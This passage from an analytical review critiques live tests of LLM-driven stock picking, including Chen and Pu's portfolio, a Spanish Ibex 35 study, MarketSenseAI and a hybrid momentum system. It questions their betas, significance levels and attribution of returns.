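They did not test this explanation. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the opposite pattern, with prices drifting more after bad headlines than after good ones, though mainly among small companies.

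The contrast between the model's success with winners and its failure with losers is also less clear than Chen and Pu say. With the one-day ratings, the estimated alphas of the low-rated portfolios were mostly between −0.10% and −0.20% a day, about as far below zero as the top group's alpha was above it, but they were too uncertain to be significant. In the appendix, Chen and Pu describe the 20 lowest-rated stocks as clearly trailing the market, since they ended close to where they started while the index rose. With the one-week ratings, however, the bottom 20 kept up with the index. The study therefore provides only weak evidence either way on whether the model can identify losers.

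### An implausibly low beta

The regression gives the top 20 a market beta of only 0.30, and Chen and Pu call the portfolio defensive. But its most frequent holdings were Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft, and a portfolio dominated by large technology companies normally moves at least as much as the market.

A mismatch in timing could explain the low figure. Chen and Pu measure the portfolio's return from one opening to the next, but standard published factor returns run from one close to the next. Monday's portfolio return would run from Monday morning to Tuesday morning, while Monday's market return would run from Friday afternoon to Monday afternoon. If the whole market jumped on Monday night, the gain would appear in the portfolio's Monday return but the market's Tuesday return. The regression would miss much of the connection between the two and underestimate beta.

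Chen and Pu do not mention adjusting the factors for this, and their other results also suggest they didn't. In their tables, the 100 highest-rated stocks have a beta of 0.35 and the 100 lowest-rated have a beta of 0.41. The stocks in a broad index have an average beta of about 1 when weighted by market value, so it would be surprising if both ends of the ranking were really so far below that.

An underestimated beta inflates alpha when the market rises. Suppose T-bills returned about 3% over the test, while the market returned 26%. With a beta of 0.3, T-bills and market exposure would account for 3 + 0.3 × (26 − 3) = 9.9 points of the portfolio's 50% return, leaving an alpha of about 40 points. With a beta of 1, the alpha would be 24 points, and with a beta of 1.2 it would be about 19. The portfolio would still have beaten the market by a wide margin, but roughly half of the reported alpha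 could come from underestimating beta.

The same timing mismatch would make the estimates of the other factor exposures less accurate. The portfolio leaned strongly toward growth stocks by the paper's own estimate, and the true tilt may have been larger. Matching the times would also remove some noise from the regression, so the t-statistic could rise or fall.

### One significant result among many

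Even if the regression is right, a t-statistic of 2.46 leaves a wide range of possible alphas. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 33 basis points a day, or 9% to 83% a year.

Chen and Pu also examined several portfolio sizes and four rating periods. A t-statistic of 2.46 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so the p-value would have to be below 0.0125 for four tests and below about 0.003 for sixteen. The threshold for sixteen is too strict here because the portfolios overlap heavily. The overlap also means that the significant alphas for the one-week and one-month ratings provide little independent confirmation, but they do show that Chen and Pu did not pick a single good result from a set of bad ones.

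The paper also reports two different alphas. Its text and abstract give 0.184% a day, but its regression tables, based on 158 days, give 0.334% (t = 2.96) and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. One set of figures may come from an earlier version of the data. However, the standard error in the text is about a third smaller than in the tables, and at the same volatility, a reduction that large would require about 360 days of returns. The test lasted only about 200 trading days, so the calculation must have changed in some other way too.

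The one-month ratings' alpha of 0.17% a day, or 43% a year, is also hard to reconcile with their Sharpe ratio of only 0.49. If the portfolio's volatility was 20%, that ratio means it earned about 10% a year above T-bills. Both figures could be right only if its market and style exposures had reduced its return by about 33 percentage points a year, which is unlikely in a rising market for a portfolio with a positive beta.

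Because the portfolio is weighted by market value, a few companies can determine much of its return. If Nvidia and Microsoft were worth $4 trillion each and the other 18 companies averaged $250 billion, those two would make up 64% of the portfolio. Chen and Pu report that the gains built up smoothly rather than in a few jumps, so one lucky day does not explain them. But the test began near the market's low in April 2025 and ended after a strong rise, so a model that consistently favored the largest technology companies could have done well without learning anything from each day's news.

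Researchers could use the recorded ratings to test whether the profit depended on the model's daily research. They could replace each day's top 20 stocks with the list from a randomly chosen earlier day. If the returns barely changed, the profit came from the model's general preferences instead.

The model's ratings also varied randomly from one request to the next. In a separate experiment, Chen and Pu asked about 30 stocks roughly 350 times each. The average ratings were very stable, but the single ratings used in the main test had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with those averages. Asking again on the same night would probably have produced a somewhat different top 20. Chen and Pu also always used the latest version of the model, so their result does not describe a single model that an investor could still use.

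New data would help more than further analysis of the same months. The ratings after January 2026 are a natural test, because Chen and Pu had published their method by then. Even if the advantage was real, it may have shrunk as more investors began using AI. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* introduces a live benchmark that avoids this problem by asking AI systems to explain price moves around earnings announcements rather than predict them.

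### The same months in Spain

The closest independent test covers the same ten months but a different market. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's Ibex 35 index at the start of each month. Both researchers work for Spain's securities regulator. They built a portfolio for each service by buying the five stocks with the highest scores and shorting the five with the lowest.

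They used three methods. In the first, they simply asked the model which stocks would beat the market. In the second, they gave it a formula with fixed weights for twelve measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio, revenue growth and recent news sentiment. In the third, a person checked the model's work and had it correct its mistakes.

| Method | Average monthly return above the index | Share of stocks classified correctly |
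|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Fixed formula | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Formula with human corrections | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The simple request produced no significant excess return for any of the four services. The other two methods did much better, and Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that LLMs can beat the market under human supervision.

The formula may explain most of this result, however. It favours cheap, growing companies with low debt and rising share prices, and a spreadsheet could calculate most of it from accurate data. The models often got the data wrong. One used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, to assess the Spanish travel-technology firm Amadeus. Others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign. Correcting such errors, which brings the scores closer to what the formula would give without an LLM, raised the average return. The simple request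 is a better test of the models' own judgment, and it produced little evidence of skill.

The t-statistics are also fragile because they rest on ten monthly returns. Multiplying each monthly information ratio (the average excess return divided by its volatility) by √10 gives a simple t-statistic, which has to exceed 2.26 to be statistically significant with so few observations. Of the eight combinations of service and method that used the formula, only the two with Gemini pass. The human corrections also sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month, the day the portfolio's returns started. The reviewers were supposed to use only earlier information, but they could have seen how prices had begun to move.

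The Spanish test is too small to contradict Chen and Pu's result. It also doesn't confirm the result, because the models showed no clear skill in the part that relied on their own judgment.

### MarketSenseAI's strong buys

Fatouros and Metaxas (2026) report on a longer-running live ranking in *Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?*. It comes from MarketSenseAI, a commercial system that their company operates. Four LLM agents study a company's news, accounts and share price, as well as the wider economy. A fifth combines their reports into a monthly rating from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

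From September 2024 to March 2026, the system rated 467 stocks in the S&P 500 and gave a "strong buy" to about 35 of them each month. An equal-weighted portfolio of those stocks returned 46.8% over the 19 months before costs, compared with 21.6% for an equal-weighted portfolio of all 467. Fatouros and Metaxas also drew 10,000 sets of random portfolios with the same number of stocks each month, and only 0.3% of those sets did as well.

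That comparison makes the result look more certain than it is. The random portfolios are spread across unrelated companies, but the system's picks seem to have moved together. Their returns ranked in the top or bottom 5% of the random portfolios in 11 of the 19 months, compared with about two months expected by chance. When picks share a theme, a few good months can produce a large total. January 2026 accounted for 47% of the summed monthly lead over the other stocks.

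A t-test on the 19 monthly leads, which allows for this, gives a t-statistic of only about 1.3. Fatouros and Metaxas regressed the picks' returns on the market and found an alpha of 1.18% a month, with a t-statistic of 1.45. The beta was 0.87, so the picks did not win by taking more market risk. In a second test, on 94 of the largest companies over 35 months, the picks also beat their benchmark, returning 93.2% against 62.7%, but 17% of the random portfolios did at least as well as the picks.

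The system was poor at identifying losers. Stocks rated "strong sell" gained an average of 2.98% over the following month, twice as much as those rated "strong buy". Fatouros and Metaxas suggest that investors who had shorted these stocks had to buy them back, which pushed up the prices. The system gave only 180 "strong sell" ratings, so chance may also have played a part. Both this test and Chen and Pu's took place largely in a rising market, when weak companies' shares can rebound sharply, so the shared difficulty with losers may be due more to the period than to the LLMs.

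### A gain the language model did not earn

A high return can also come from a part of the system that doesn't use an LLM. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid system in a paper-trading account, which gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. The system was designed to use Claude Haiku 4.5 as a news analyst and an economic analyst, but during the recorded period it ran on deterministic fallbacks, the fixed rules it follows when it has no usable answer from the model.

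The return came from a momentum strategy. The program ranked stocks by their gains over the past one and three months and aimed to hold the top ten. The strategy's largest drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for SPY, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than SPY's. Ignoring borrowing costs, an investor would have earned more over those months at the same risk by borrowing to buy SPY.

Claude would have had little influence on the choice of stocks anyway. Momentum alone determined which stocks entered the portfolio. A composite score counted for 5% of the formula for their weights, and news sentiment made up about 15% of that score. The economic analyst could affect how much cash the account held, which was normally up to 20%.

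Jia and colleagues also simulated versions of the system with and without Claude's reports. All three main versions returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. Giving Claude direct control over the cash level produced the highest return, but Claude set cash at 5% on nearly every day, and a rule that always held 5% did about as well without calling a model. The simulated returns are unreliable, since they exceeded the real account's return by 25.8 percentage points over the same dates, but the comparison gives no sign that the LLM improved returns.

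### Earnings forecasts and fund returns

Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm that uses LLMs to choose stocks, reports that its system is right 68% of the time about the direction of earnings estimates. The claim concerns company profits, not share prices. It also can't be judged without a base rate, because if 68% of the estimates in the test went up, a program that always answered "up" would score just as well.

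Even a forecast that beats the base rate may not make money, because the share price may already reflect it. The 68% figure therefore doesn't measure the return of Intelligent Alpha's fund, which also depends on the prices it paid, the size of its positions and its fees.

An audited fund record would avoid several weaknesses of the tests above. Its returns would be after costs, and the manager could not leave out bad months. Researchers would still need to make the usual adjustment for market and style exposure, and to know how often people overrode the model. Few live records of any kind cover a long period. In March 2026, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk believed that their ten-month test was the longest live evaluation of an LLM-based investment strategy, although MarketSenseAI's record already went back to May 2023.
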